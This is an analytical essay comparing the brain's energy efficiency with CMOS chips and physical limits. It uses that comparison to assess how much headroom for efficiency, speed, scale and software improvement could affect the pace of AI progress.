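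The ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated for CMOS is similar to the results in the last two rows. Scaled to 8 bits by the square law, it allows 1.2 × 10^15 operations per joule, about 24 times the brain's 5 × 10^13. The close agreement is partly luck, since the ceiling is uncertain by a factor of five. But it suggests that even conventional chips could eventually perform synaptic operations with somewhat less energy than the brain does.

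In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimated that brains used 30 times less energy than graphics chips for a similar number of operations. Chips have since narrowed the gap. Nvidia's Rubin reaches 7.6 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule at its peak, so the brain is now about seven times more efficient on the assumptions in the table. The gap is larger in practice, because chips rarely run at their peak and use extra energy to fetch weights, whereas a synapse stores its weight where it is used.

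Cannell argued in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that Yudkowsky's claim concerned irreversible machines. Yudkowsky had blamed the brain's inefficiency on pumping ions along its axons, which Cannell thought would be irrelevant to a comparison with exotic superconducting or optical computers. If so, half a million is much too high, and the table suggests something between 20 and a few hundred. But *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* refers to "the thermodynamic limit for its temperature", which most naturally means the Landauer limit. Pumping ions is a good explanation of why the brain is so far above that limit, and on this reading half a million is plausible.

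### What would narrow the range

The most useful missing measurement is how precisely a single synapse in a living cortex responds to a single spike, because the minimum energy for an analog operation is about a thousand times higher at 8 bits of precision than at 3. This measurement would also limit how many bits a synaptic operation could plausibly erase. The number of spikes that reach synapses each second is uncertain by a factor of 100, partly because estimates of the average firing rate differ by a factor of ten.

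As Carlsmith notes, neuroscientists cannot yet record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, so they do not know what pattern of signals a neuron normally receives. Recording from a large sample of synapses in awake animals would help estimate both the precision and the rate, but not how many synaptic operations a given piece of thinking requires, because that depends on how the brain's circuits use them.

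## What evolution could not change and a designer could

Whether a designer could do much better than the brain depends partly on how well evolution optimises. If evolution usually comes close to the best design possible under its restrictions, a designer under the same restrictions will gain little. Large gains would then have to come from avoiding restrictions that apply to animals but not to machines.

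### Molecular machines

Yudkowsky's example of a well-optimised part was ATP synthase. Noji and Ueno (2022), in *How Does F1-ATPase Generate Torque?*, review experiments on one half of this enzyme, which by itself runs in reverse and splits ATP to turn a shaft. By watching single molecules rotate, researchers found that the motor uses three ATP molecules per turn and gets about 8 × 10^-20 joules (20 kT) of work from each, nearly all the energy that splitting ATP releases.

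The motor converts energy but does not compute. Making a protein is closer to computing, because a ribosome reads a genetic message and picks the right amino acid at each step. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (2017) estimates that this takes about 26 times the energy set by a generalised Landauer limit, and that supercomputers are about five orders of magnitude less efficient than the ribosome.

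In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell generalizes from such cases. He writes that cells copy DNA with close to the minimum energy and that biology is near "pareto-optimal" at this scale. A Pareto-optimal design cannot be improved on one measure without doing worse on another.

Bacteria provide a counterexample. *E. coli* finds food by sensing whether the concentration of a chemical rises as it swims. The molecules reach the cell at random intervals, which limits how accurately any cell can sense the change. In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria come close to this limit, and many biologists accepted their view. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues tested it in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024) by tracking swimming cells and measuring the activity of a signalling enzyme inside single cells. The cells captured at most about 1.4% of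 the available information where the concentration changed gradually, rising to about 10% where it changed more steeply. Nearly all the loss came from noise in the cell's own signalling.

Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, calls the result striking because it challenges a long-standing view. The result also counts against Yudkowsky's rule of thumb that evolution perfects old and vital parts, since bacteria probably swam towards food long before any animal had a brain. Evolution may have left the loss in place because even a hundredfold improvement in sensing might do little to help bacteria eat and divide, which is what natural selection favours. According to *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), an ideal cell would move towards food only a few times faster.

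### Wiring and coding in the brain

Longer nerve fibres take up more space and use more energy, so evolution should favour layouts that keep them short. Kaiser and Hilgetag tested this in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths* (2006), using a computer to rearrange the parts of real nervous systems while keeping every connection. Rearranging 95 areas of the macaque cortex shortened the total wiring by 32%, and rearranging the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* shortened it by 48%. *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics*, a study of 280 people, found that none of their brains had the shortest layout either.

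The extra wire may be worth having. Long connections let a signal reach its destination in fewer steps, and the shortest layout isn't necessarily the most economical. *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network* describes earlier work in which the worm's real layout came closest to the optimum when the penalty for a connection rose with the square of its length. Even if all the extra wire were waste, the gap would be very small compared with the orders of magnitude in the "room at the bottom" argument, because the real layouts use less than twice as much wire as the rearranged ones.

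*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) describes a model built from the measured connections in a fly's visual system. Some randomly rewired versions were more accurate at visual tasks, but only by adding many long connections. Those with the same total wiring and the same mix of lengths were always less accurate than the model with the fly's real wiring, but only slightly. The fly's wiring is therefore close to the best possible for the amount of wire it uses.

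Evolution has also limited the space neural signals take up and the energy they use. Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin explain in *Why a Bigger Brain?* that faster firing requires thicker axons. Doubling the firing rate doubles an axon's diameter, which quadruples its volume and the energy it needs. Each extra spike also carries less information than the last. Sterling and Laughlin derive three rules from this: send only what is needed, send it as slowly as acceptable, and keep wires short and thin. Insects and mammals both follow these rules despite half a billion years of separate evolution.

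Cannell makes a similar argument about what neurons compute. In *Brain Efficiency*, he notes that neighbouring points in a natural image usually have similar brightness, and that the retina's filters remove much of this repetition before the signal enters the optic nerve. The first visual area of the cortex then detects simple features such as edges. Artificial networks trained on natural images learn similar features in their early layers. Cannell takes this as strong evidence that the brain's circuits are efficient, since evolution and engineers arrived at the same solution separately.

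The evidence is good for early vision, where the task is simple and theory explains why these features are useful, but weaker for the brain as a whole. Many of the networks Cannell cites had brain-like restrictions built in, such as connections only between neighbouring units, so some of the similarity comes from the designers. Two methods can also arrive at similar designs because both make small improvements to what they already have, in which case both would miss a very different and better design.

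### Which restrictions affect efficiency

Evolution has to work with parts that grow, using materials an animal can eat, while engineers can use purified silicon, vacuum chambers and temperatures that would kill any cell. But by these rough judgements, some of the restrictions on evolution affect the energy of each operation much more than others.

| Restriction on evolution | Effect on energy per operation | Effect on size or speed |
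|---|---|---|
| Small steps from working ancestors | Possibly large | Possibly large |
| No metal wires | Small at ordinary chip voltages | Signals travel about a million times more slowly |
| Growth from a single cell | Little, but every brain must learn from scratch | Rules out most fast materials |
| Self-repair and upkeep | A factor of 1.3 to 1.7 at most | Little |
| Limited food | None, or an improvement | Holds power to about 20 watts |
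| Birth | None | Limits the size of a newborn's head |

The first restriction, that every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce, matters most for efficiency. A designer can abandon ions altogether, but animals could not switch from ions to electrons even if electrons were better, because a partial conversion would be fatal.

Metal wires would mainly make the brain faster. Nerve fibres and copper wires use similar amounts of energy to carry a bit over a given distance, so metal would save energy only at voltages much lower than chips use now. The brain spends 25–40% of its energy on work other than signalling, and the figure for upkeep assumes that a machine would avoid all of that spending.

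Each brain grows from a single cell and has to do its own learning, which takes a lot of energy. A brain that runs on 20 watts for 30 years uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, and what it has learned is lost when it dies. A designer can copy a trained network in minutes, so the energy used to train it can be spread over any number of copies.

Scarce food has probably made the brain more efficient, since an animal with a wasteful brain needs to find more to eat. But it also limits how large and fast a brain can be. Birth limits size too, but it cannot be the only limit. *Brain Efficiency* notes that elephants have about 250 billion neurons, three times as many as humans, and that long-finned pilot whales have nearly twice as many neocortical neurons as humans. The size of the human pelvis doesn't constrain either animal, yet their brains have stayed within the same order of magnitude as ours.

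A designer can therefore keep the brain's useful features and drop its restrictions. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach, called "biologically informed engineering", over copying biology for its own sake.

### Why the brain is slow

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second. A computer's clock ticks about a billion times a second, and its signals travel at around half the speed of light. Computers are about a million times faster on both measures. As Cannell points out, signals in both brains and computers can therefore travel about 10 centimetres, roughly the width of a brain, in the time between firings or clock ticks.

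Cannell argues that the brain is slow in order to save energy. If each operation takes a fixed amount of energy, power rises in proportion to speed. He assumes that the brain uses 10 watts at a top rate of 1,000 steps a second, so it would need 10 kilowatts at a million steps a second and 10 megawatts at a billion. The brain's low voltage can't fully explain its slowness, because by his estimate transistors running at the same 70 millivolts could still switch a thousand times faster than neurons.

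The arithmetic is right, but the 10-megawatt brain would also finish each thought in a millionth of the time, so each thought would take the same energy as before. Running slowly reduces the power a brain needs, which matters to an animal that can find only so much food in a day.

With power fixed at 10 watts, a designer has to choose between a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. Cannell thinks the large memory is better for anything that learns, because a learner has to store what it has experienced. By his estimate, the brain's synapses hold about 10^15 bits, and a person takes in about the same amount over a lifetime, after compression, a match he doubts is a coincidence.

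Some systems, such as axons and reversible circuits, use less energy per operation when they run slowly. Axons do so because fast firing requires thicker axons. An ordinary chip wire saves much less energy this way unless the designer also lowers the voltage.

Unlike evolution, a designer can supply ten megawatts, which is a tenth of what Nvidia's advertised 100-megawatt data centre uses. Chip owners also have a reason to run their hardware fast, because the chips cost more than the electricity. An H100 costs the same even if it sits idle half the time, whereas an animal needs less food when its neurons rest.

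Cannell concludes in *Brain Efficiency* that a superintelligence on conventional hardware would be little faster than an artificial brain built from similar chips with the same clock speed. His conclusion still allows both machines to think far faster than a human. He reasons that the brain already solves problems in very few steps. People recognise an image in about a tenth of a second, and each step takes about 10 milliseconds, so there is time for only about ten steps in a row.

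But slowness also limits which methods a brain can use, as Yudkowsky pointed out. A million steps in a row would take a brain nearly three hours. A chip that needed 100 clock cycles for each step would finish in a tenth of a second. If some problems have solutions with many steps but few operations in total, a fast machine could use them to save energy, though they would have been too slow to be useful in an evolved brain. Cannell thinks such savings are small, because a serial machine has to keep fetching data from a distant memory. No one knows how many of the tasks involved in thinking have such solutions.

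### Could human-quality thought run 10,000 times faster?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate the speed advantage in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Transistors can switch billions of times a second, they write, while even an unusually fast neuron fires only about a hundred times. If it took 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike, a transistor switching a billion times a second could do the work of a million spikes each second, 10,000 times as many as the neuron. They conclude that human-quality thinking could run 10,000 times faster, even on modern hardware.

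If an "operation" means one transistor switching once, 1,000 operations is far too few. A spike reaches 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, and a single 4-bit multiplication takes about 300 switches, so the total is between 300,000 and 3 million. But most of these switches can happen at the same time, and speed depends on how many have to happen one after another. A chip could multiply 10,000 inputs at once and then add the results in pairs, which takes 14 rounds. At ten clock cycles per round, the whole calculation would take about 150 cycles, so 1,000 cycles is a generous allowance, at least for a simple model of a neuron.

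Existing AI systems are much slower than this suggests. Ege Erdil explains why in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). Nvidia's A100 chip ran at 1.41 billion cycles a second but needed at least 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,300 cycles, for any matrix multiplication, because of delays in fetching data and starting each job. Using the chip efficiently required multiplications that lasted about 100 microseconds each. A language model with 100 layers does about 200 of these in a row for each token, which takes 20 milliseconds and gives 50 tokens per second.

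Cannell puts the speed of human thought at about 10 tokens per second, so a model running at 50 would be only five times as fast as a person. At the A100's minimum of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same model could produce about 1,100 tokens per second, or 110 times the human rate, but most of the chip's capacity would go unused. Some companies, such as Groq and Cerebras, design chips to reduce such delays. *llms can be faster*, a note on Gwern Branwen's website, presents their fast demonstrations as a way to imagine minds much quicker than ours without being much smarter.

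Arithmetic is not the main obstacle to running a brain faster. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, running it 10,000 times faster takes 10^19 operations per second. About 570 of Nvidia's Rubin chips could supply that at their peak 8-bit speed, using 1.3 megawatts.

Memory is a harder problem. Cannell calculates that moving 10^15 bits of connection strengths three centimetres, from separate memory chips to the processor, takes about 3 kilojoules. Doing this 100 times a second would use 300 kilowatts, and doing it 10,000 times faster would use 3 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. Even with the lower wire losses from the capacitor formula, the faster rate would use about 400 megawatts. A fast artificial brain would therefore need to store its connection strengths beside the circuits that use them, as real brains do.

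In the discussion under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed a machine with a separate multiplier for every connection in a model. A model with 175 billion connections would need 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, or about twice that if the calculation leaves out the H100's sparse mode. The engineer estimated that the machine could run about a million times faster than the brain.

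Erdil replied that the speed of light would prevent this at the scale of a brain. With 10^15 multipliers, the chips would cover about two square kilometres, and a signal could cross them only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer answered that each group of chips could handle one layer of the network and run on its own clock.

If the machine had 100 layers, each would cover a square about 140 metres wide. Light crosses that distance in about half a microsecond, so a signal would take at least 50 microseconds to pass through all the layers. A person takes about 100 milliseconds to recognise an image, roughly 2,000 times as long. Stacking the chips and sharing each multiplier among many connections would shorten the distances, so a 10,000-fold speedup is not obviously out of reach for a purpose-built machine made of present-day transistors. That speedup is far beyond the systems Erdil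 described, and clock speeds alone do not show that anyone could build such a machine at a reasonable cost.

The estimate also assumes that software can match human thinking in about as many steps as the brain takes, which isn't guaranteed. Erdil recalls that ordinary computers in 1997 could play chess at the level of the best humans only if they had far more time. The speed advantage also varies enormously between tasks. By his figures, computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do, but a language model in early 2024 wrote only about 20 times faster than a person types.

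### Heat and size

A smaller brain would have shorter wires and faster communication. Cannell estimates, based on the space that synapses and wiring need, that the brain is probably about ten times wider than it has to be, and at most a hundred times wider. He suggests that it stays large partly because a smaller brain would overheat.

Cannell shows this with the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which relates a surface's temperature to the power it radiates. The brain gives off 10 watts through about 0.01 square metres, or 1,000 watts per square metre, similar to strong sunlight. If it lost heat only by radiation, it would settle at around 90 °C. If it were ten times narrower and used the same power, it would reach about 1,180 kelvin. If it were a hundred times narrower, it would reach about 3,750 kelvin, which he compares to the surface of the Sun, although the Sun's surface is about 2,000 kelvin hotter.

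These temperatures have little bearing on a real brain or computer, because neither relies on radiation to get rid of heat. Blood carries heat away from the brain, and evaporating sweat removes it from the skin. About three-quarters of a litre of blood flows through the brain each minute, and the brain's 20 watts of heat warm it by less than half a degree. Cannell mentions sweating and describes the brain as actively cooled, but his temperatures don't account for this cooling.

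His own example is a graphics chip, whose heat output he puts at close to a million watts per square metre. By the same formula, the chip should get hot enough to melt, at about 2,050 kelvin, yet a good cooling system keeps such chips below about 100 °C. A brain ten times narrower would give off a tenth as much heat per square metre as the chip.

Cannell's estimate also assumes that the smaller brain would use as much power as before. But if wiring takes about 90% of the energy, as he believes, making every wire ten times shorter would cut the total from 10 watts to 1.9. The heat per square metre would then rise 19-fold instead of 100-fold.

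Cooling becomes difficult at very high speeds. Removing 10 megawatts of heat takes about 48 litres of water a second if the water warms by 50°C, or about 4.4 litres a second if it boils away. Pumps can easily move that much, but getting the water through something the size of a brain would take a dense network of channels, which would leave less room for circuits. The inside of a solid block is harder to cool than a flat sheet, which is one reason processors are flat.

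A designer can avoid the problem by spreading the machine over a building. This makes the wires longer, but the delay is still short compared with delays in the brain. Light crosses 100 metres in a third of a microsecond. The fastest nerve signal takes about a millisecond to cross the brain, or 3,000 times as long.

### Birds and aircraft

Flight is another problem that both evolution and engineers have solved. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares the efficiency of two animals and ten flying machines. It measures efficiency as distance travelled per unit of energy, and also as that distance multiplied by the flier's weight, to account for how much large aircraft carry. The table shows some of the results, using middle estimates where AI Impacts gives a range.

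| Flier | Metres per kilojoule | Kilogram-metres per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 350,000 | 0.21 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 2.2 |
| Spirit of Butt's Farm (model aircraft) | 32 | 0.12 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.61 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered drone) | 1,490 | 112 |

The butterfly flies much farther than the 747 on the same amount of energy because it weighs almost nothing. According to *flights of wonder*, a post comparing the two, it can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry, not counting any help from the wind. The 747 is more efficient when the comparison includes weight as well as distance.

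The Zephyr appears to beat the albatross 50-fold on the second measure, but its score leaves out the solar energy it collects in flight. The albatross also gets energy from the wind, so it is hard to say which is more efficient. Before AI Impacts added the Zephyr in 2022, the best animal beat the best machine by a factor of two to eight on this measure. None of these fliers evolved or was built purely to score well on either measure, and AI Impacts treats the results as weak evidence about what evolution or engineers could achieve.

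Neither measure includes speed or the number of passengers, and jets easily beat birds on both. The commenter Vaniver raised this in response to Cannell, and it comes up again in the discussion under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. An albatross carries each kilogram of its weight three or four times as far as a 747 does on the same energy, but airlines fly 747s because jet fuel is affordable and passengers want to arrive quickly. Similarly, the brain could be close to the best possible design for an animal that has to think on 20 watts and still be far slower than a machine with more power.

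## What the headroom means for the pace of AI progress

Cannell studied the brain's efficiency because he thought it would show how suddenly AI could overtake people. If the brain is a million times less efficient than the best practical hardware, computers that match it could still become a million times more efficient. Cannell thought this would take about two decades at the usual pace, and perhaps much less if AI designed its own successors. But if the brain is already near the limit, engineers will have made most of the possible improvement by the time they match it, so no great leap can follow.

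The estimate of two decades was optimistic, since a millionfold gain in efficiency at 40% a year takes 41 years. A more serious problem is that the argument ties an AI's ability to its energy efficiency, when a developer can also make an AI more capable by giving it more electrical power or better software.

### Larger machines

In the discussion under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Habryka argued that a superintelligence could run on a single power station even if no hardware could be more efficient than the brain. He thought improvements of 10 to 30 orders of magnitude were possible without packing more computing into the same space. That estimate is too high for one power station, but a gigawatt is still 50 million times the brain's 20 watts, a large increase of nearly eight orders of magnitude.

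Cannell replied that a gigawatt would power about a million graphics chips and was almost 100 times what the largest official supercomputer consumed. He estimated that such a data centre would cost over $100 billion and require Nvidia to make ten times as many high-end chips a year. He also doubted that the AI running on it could easily overpower humanity.

Three years later, companies were building on this scale. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) reports that the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, is expected to draw 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion. Chip production has also grown. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

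Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every 10 months and its computing capacity every 7 months. In a year, power grows 2.3-fold and computing 3.3-fold, so computing per watt grows about 1.4-fold, the same rate as for individual chips. Measured in doublings, 70% of the growth in computing comes from using more power and the rest from better efficiency. Both trends include sites that companies have yet to finish, but they support Habryka's point that developers can make up for poor efficiency by building larger machines.

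### What the electricity costs

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, told Cannell that energy efficiency was irrelevant to predicting human-level AI, because electricity made up less than a tenth of the cost of computing. He compared it to "cheese efficiency", saying that an AI that needed a billion kilograms of cheese a second would be impractical, but that nobody studies cheese to forecast AI. They agreed that an AI using a billion times as much energy as a brain would be unaffordable, but that using a thousand times as much would not stop anyone from building one.

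Byrnes made the same point by comparing electricity costs with wages. A machine that used 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, compared with the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. A machine could use about 3,600 times the brain's power before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker.

The hardware costs far more than the electricity. Epoch AI modelled a one-gigawatt data centre and found that owning and running it costs $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, a 20-kilowatt machine would cost $170,000 a year, or about $19 an hour. Byrnes is right about the electricity, but his machine would cost more than a minimum-wage worker once the other costs are included. Cannell expected early human-level AI to need only about one kilowatt per copy, which would bring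 the full cost down to about a dollar an hour.

Epoch AI's model also shows that the cost of electricity relative to hardware has hardly changed since 2023, when Ho and colleagues estimated that five years of power for an H100 cost a tenth as much as the chip. The model assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the equipment runs at 71% of its capacity on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14%. The site then spends about $590 million a year on electricity, or 7% of its total cost of $8.5 billion. Servers account for 60% of the total, so electricity costs about 12% as much as the servers.

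A chip that needed no electricity at all would therefore make computing only about 7% cheaper, plus some savings on cooling and electrical equipment.

In the long run, however, energy sets a minimum cost for computing. If chips and buildings became free but efficiency and electricity prices stayed the same, computing would still cost about one 14th of what it does today. A 200-fold gain in efficiency would lower that minimum to about one 2,900th of today's cost. Ho and colleagues warn that an end to efficiency gains could make very large training runs unaffordable. Their estimated limit on efficiency matters much more for how cheap computing can eventually become than for the cost of the first human-level AI.

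### Whether power shortages change the answer

Electricity can be hard to get even when it is cheap. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that data centres' demand for power is growing 19% a year while the grid is growing 2%. Goldman Sachs warned in October that the US grid was becoming AI's biggest bottleneck, according to *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026).

The main problem seems to be delivering electricity. Gillett argues that the United States has enough for its data centres but struggles to get it to them. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) also blames a shortage of grid connections and notes that companies are installing their own gas turbines. xAI used turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

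Companies can afford to pay extra for power from turbines. If it cost twice as much as grid power, the total cost of the one-gigawatt site would rise by only 7%. Leaving the finished site idle for six months would waste nearly $4 billion, which is more than its electricity would cost for six years.

The power shortage makes efficiency more valuable. A company with a one-gigawatt connection can do twice as much computing if its chips are twice as efficient, so it may pay a lot for more efficient chips. Efficiency can therefore limit how much computing capacity companies install over the next few years, even though it has little effect on the cost of running one AI.

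Ostrovsky expects electricity supply to keep up with demand and mentions a way to free up capacity. If data centres partly shut down when demand peaks, cutting their annual electricity use by just 0.25%, the US grid would have 76 gigawatts to spare. US AI data centres might need 100 gigawatts by 2030. The technical difficulties are significant, or companies would already be doing this.

Cannell's case is stronger for superintelligence. He accepted that energy would not tightly constrain early human-level AI, but thought it would limit an AI meant to outthink all of humanity. The world produces less than 5 terawatts of electricity, enough to run at most 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each.

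That figure now looks low. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run 33 to 171 million agents based on leading models. If the chips running them drew 100 gigawatts, about three times the capacity Epoch AI estimates for all AI data centres in late 2025, each agent would use 0.6 to 3 kilowatts. The world's present electricity supply of about 3.5 terawatts could then run one to six billion agents. Cannell's limit would therefore allow about as many AIs as there are people, though the comparison is rough because an agent is not yet the equal of a person.

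### Software and production

Forethought's 2025 note estimates how much three sources of growth could add to effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better software. Software could add about 12 orders of magnitude, more efficient chips about 6, and making more chips about 5 using energy captured on Earth. More efficient chips would supply only about a quarter of the total of 23 orders of magnitude.

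To estimate how much chip production could grow, Forethought starts from AI's share of the world's electricity, which it puts at 0.1–0.3%. It assumes this share could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture by a factor of 3,000. Multiplying the two gives a 300,000-fold increase.

AI has already used some of the first factor. Thirty gigawatts of data centres running constantly at full power would use nearly 1% of the world's electricity. The second factor would multiply humanity's energy use by 3,000, from about 20 terawatts to 60,000. That is around two-thirds of the sunlight that Earth's land and oceans absorb, and ordinary solar panels could not supply it even if they covered the whole planet. The energy exists, but five orders of magnitude is far more than any realistic industry on Earth could use.

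### How Forethought reached 12 orders of magnitude

The software estimate compares the amount of computing needed to train an AI with the amount a person uses to learn.

1. A human brain performs about 10^24 operations while its owner grows up and learns.
2. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations, by supposing that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 would be as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.
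3. If GPT-6 got as much out of each operation as a person does, its training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.
4. Human learning could be improved too. People spend little of their lives on focused study, their learning material could be better, and evolution had to work within biological restrictions. Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson and Houlden (2025) that these gains could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.
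5. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The figure in step 2 already looks too high. Ostrovsky puts recent training runs for leading models at around 10^26 operations. If a model trained at that scale matched a person, the gap in step 3 would be two orders of magnitude instead of five, and the midpoint would fall to nine.

The first step is uncertain as well. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, gives 10^22 to 10^26 operations over 30 years. The gap disappears at the top of that range. The fourth step rests on judgement, and its range is so wide that the midpoint means little. Forethought calls the whole note rough.

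Cannell argues that there is much less to gain. In his view, evolution and AI researchers found essentially the same way to learn, and an AI's intelligence depends mainly on how much computing goes into training it. If so, even clever rewriting of the code would not bring gains of many orders of magnitude.

Recent progress counts against the strong form of this view. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing needed to train a model of the same ability falls about sixfold each year. If that rate held from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2026, the computing needed would fall about 800-fold, with developers still using neural networks throughout.

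A better objection is that finding software improvements also takes computing. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs used less than a quarter of the research computing at three AI developers, and much of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. An AI that automated research would still have to run experiments, so a shortage of chips could slow software progress long before it reached any limit.

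### Room at the top

Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues argued in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020) that as miniaturisation slowed, computers would have to get faster through better programs, better algorithms and more specialised hardware. In their example, a simple Python program took about seven hours to multiply two large grids of numbers. Rewriting it in C made it 47 times faster. They then spread the work over 18 processor cores, arranged the data to suit the memory and used special instructions, which cut the time to 0.41 seconds, more than 60,000 times faster than the Python program on the same machine.

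AI developers have already made most of the gains available from tuning software to hardware. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) reports that AI clusters reach 45–55% of their theoretical speed, so perfect tuning could only about double their speed. Larger gains need algorithms that do less arithmetic. Leiserson and colleagues expected gains at the top to be uneven and to diminish as programmers explored each problem.

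Litowitz and colleagues also calculate that a language model uses 5 × 10^19 times the Landauer minimum energy for the 12 bits they assign to each token. Much of this gap comes from software, because the model performs about 10^12 operations to choose each token, and no one knows how few would be enough.

The price of using AI has fallen much faster than chips have improved. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

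Part of this fall reflects competition. Prices drop 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because the first company to reach that level can briefly charge more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year and attributes about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, which is still well above the 1.4-fold annual gain in chip efficiency.

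### The ceiling and the rate of approach

A high ceiling does not mean fast progress. The next table divides Forethought's ceilings by recent growth rates. The rate for production comes from Ostrovsky's estimate that data centres' power needs double every year.

| Source of growth | Ceiling (orders of magnitude) | Recent growth per year | Years to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 6-fold | 15 |
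| Chip efficiency | 6.5 | 1.4-fold | 44 |
| Chip production, on Earth | 5.5 | 2-fold | 18 |

These rates will probably not last that long. For now, they together multiply effective compute about 17-fold a year, and chip efficiency supplies only about an eighth of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude. If AI doubled the pace of chip progress, so that efficiency nearly doubled every year, effective compute would grow about 24-fold a year instead of 17-fold.

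### What AI has contributed to chip design

The measured gains from AI in chip design are small so far. Google DeepMind says its layout program AlphaChip shortened the wires in parts of a 2024 chip by about 6% compared with human designers' layouts. Igor Markov, cited earlier on the limits of computation, disputes that the method beats conventional tools. Even if that figure is right, wires 6% shorter save only about 6% of the energy used to charge them.

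In 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs. It sped up an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling method that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future chip, but ordinary design software independently found the same improvement.

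Better use of existing designs may matter more. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia claims, according to S&P Global, that its Rubin platform delivers ten times the performance per watt of Blackwell, the previous generation. Rubin's peak 4-bit arithmetic per joule is only about 1.4 times that of the B300, a late Blackwell chip, so most of a tenfold gain would have to come from memory, networking and software. Neither Epoch AI's figure nor Nvidia's shows how much AI contributed to the gains.

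Making a chip also takes time after the design is finished. A factory needs roughly three to five months to process a wafer of advanced chips, and engineers then have to test them and correct any faults. New factories take years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. An AI that could design a chip overnight would still face these delays, and its chip would then have to replace or outnumber the ones already in use.

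AI might shorten some of these steps through better simulation and automated factories. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that physical research and development will have advanced less than digital work by 2030, but also says that companies will have strong incentives to remove the bottlenecks in physical work. New kinds of hardware, such as reversible chips, would take longer to develop than a new design for an existing factory, because engineers would first have to learn how to make them.

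### Cannell's prediction in late 2026

Cannell predicted that human-level AI would become feasible only near the end of conventional chip scaling. By some standards, AI has not clearly reached that level. The best models outperform most experts at many tasks in mathematics and programming, but in November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

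Computing efficiency has improved by more than 12 orders of magnitude since the 1940s, and CMOS has two to three left. Measured in orders of magnitude, Cannell's timing looks roughly right. It looks less accurate in years, because the remaining gains would take at least 16 years at the recent pace. If human-level AI arrives within the next few years, chips will still have most of that headroom.

He was also right that ordinary chips would still be less efficient than the brain at this stage. On the earlier assumptions, the brain performs about seven times as many operations per joule as Rubin does at its peak. But this did not hold AI back the way his argument implied, because developers used more power and improved their software.

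If the estimates for CMOS and the brain are right, conventional chips could become about 24 times as efficient as the brain. That is much less than the millionfold improvement Cannell attributed to Yudkowsky's scenario, and it would take several generations of chips. A sudden jump in ability on existing hardware would have to come from software, where the limits are least certain and progress is fastest.
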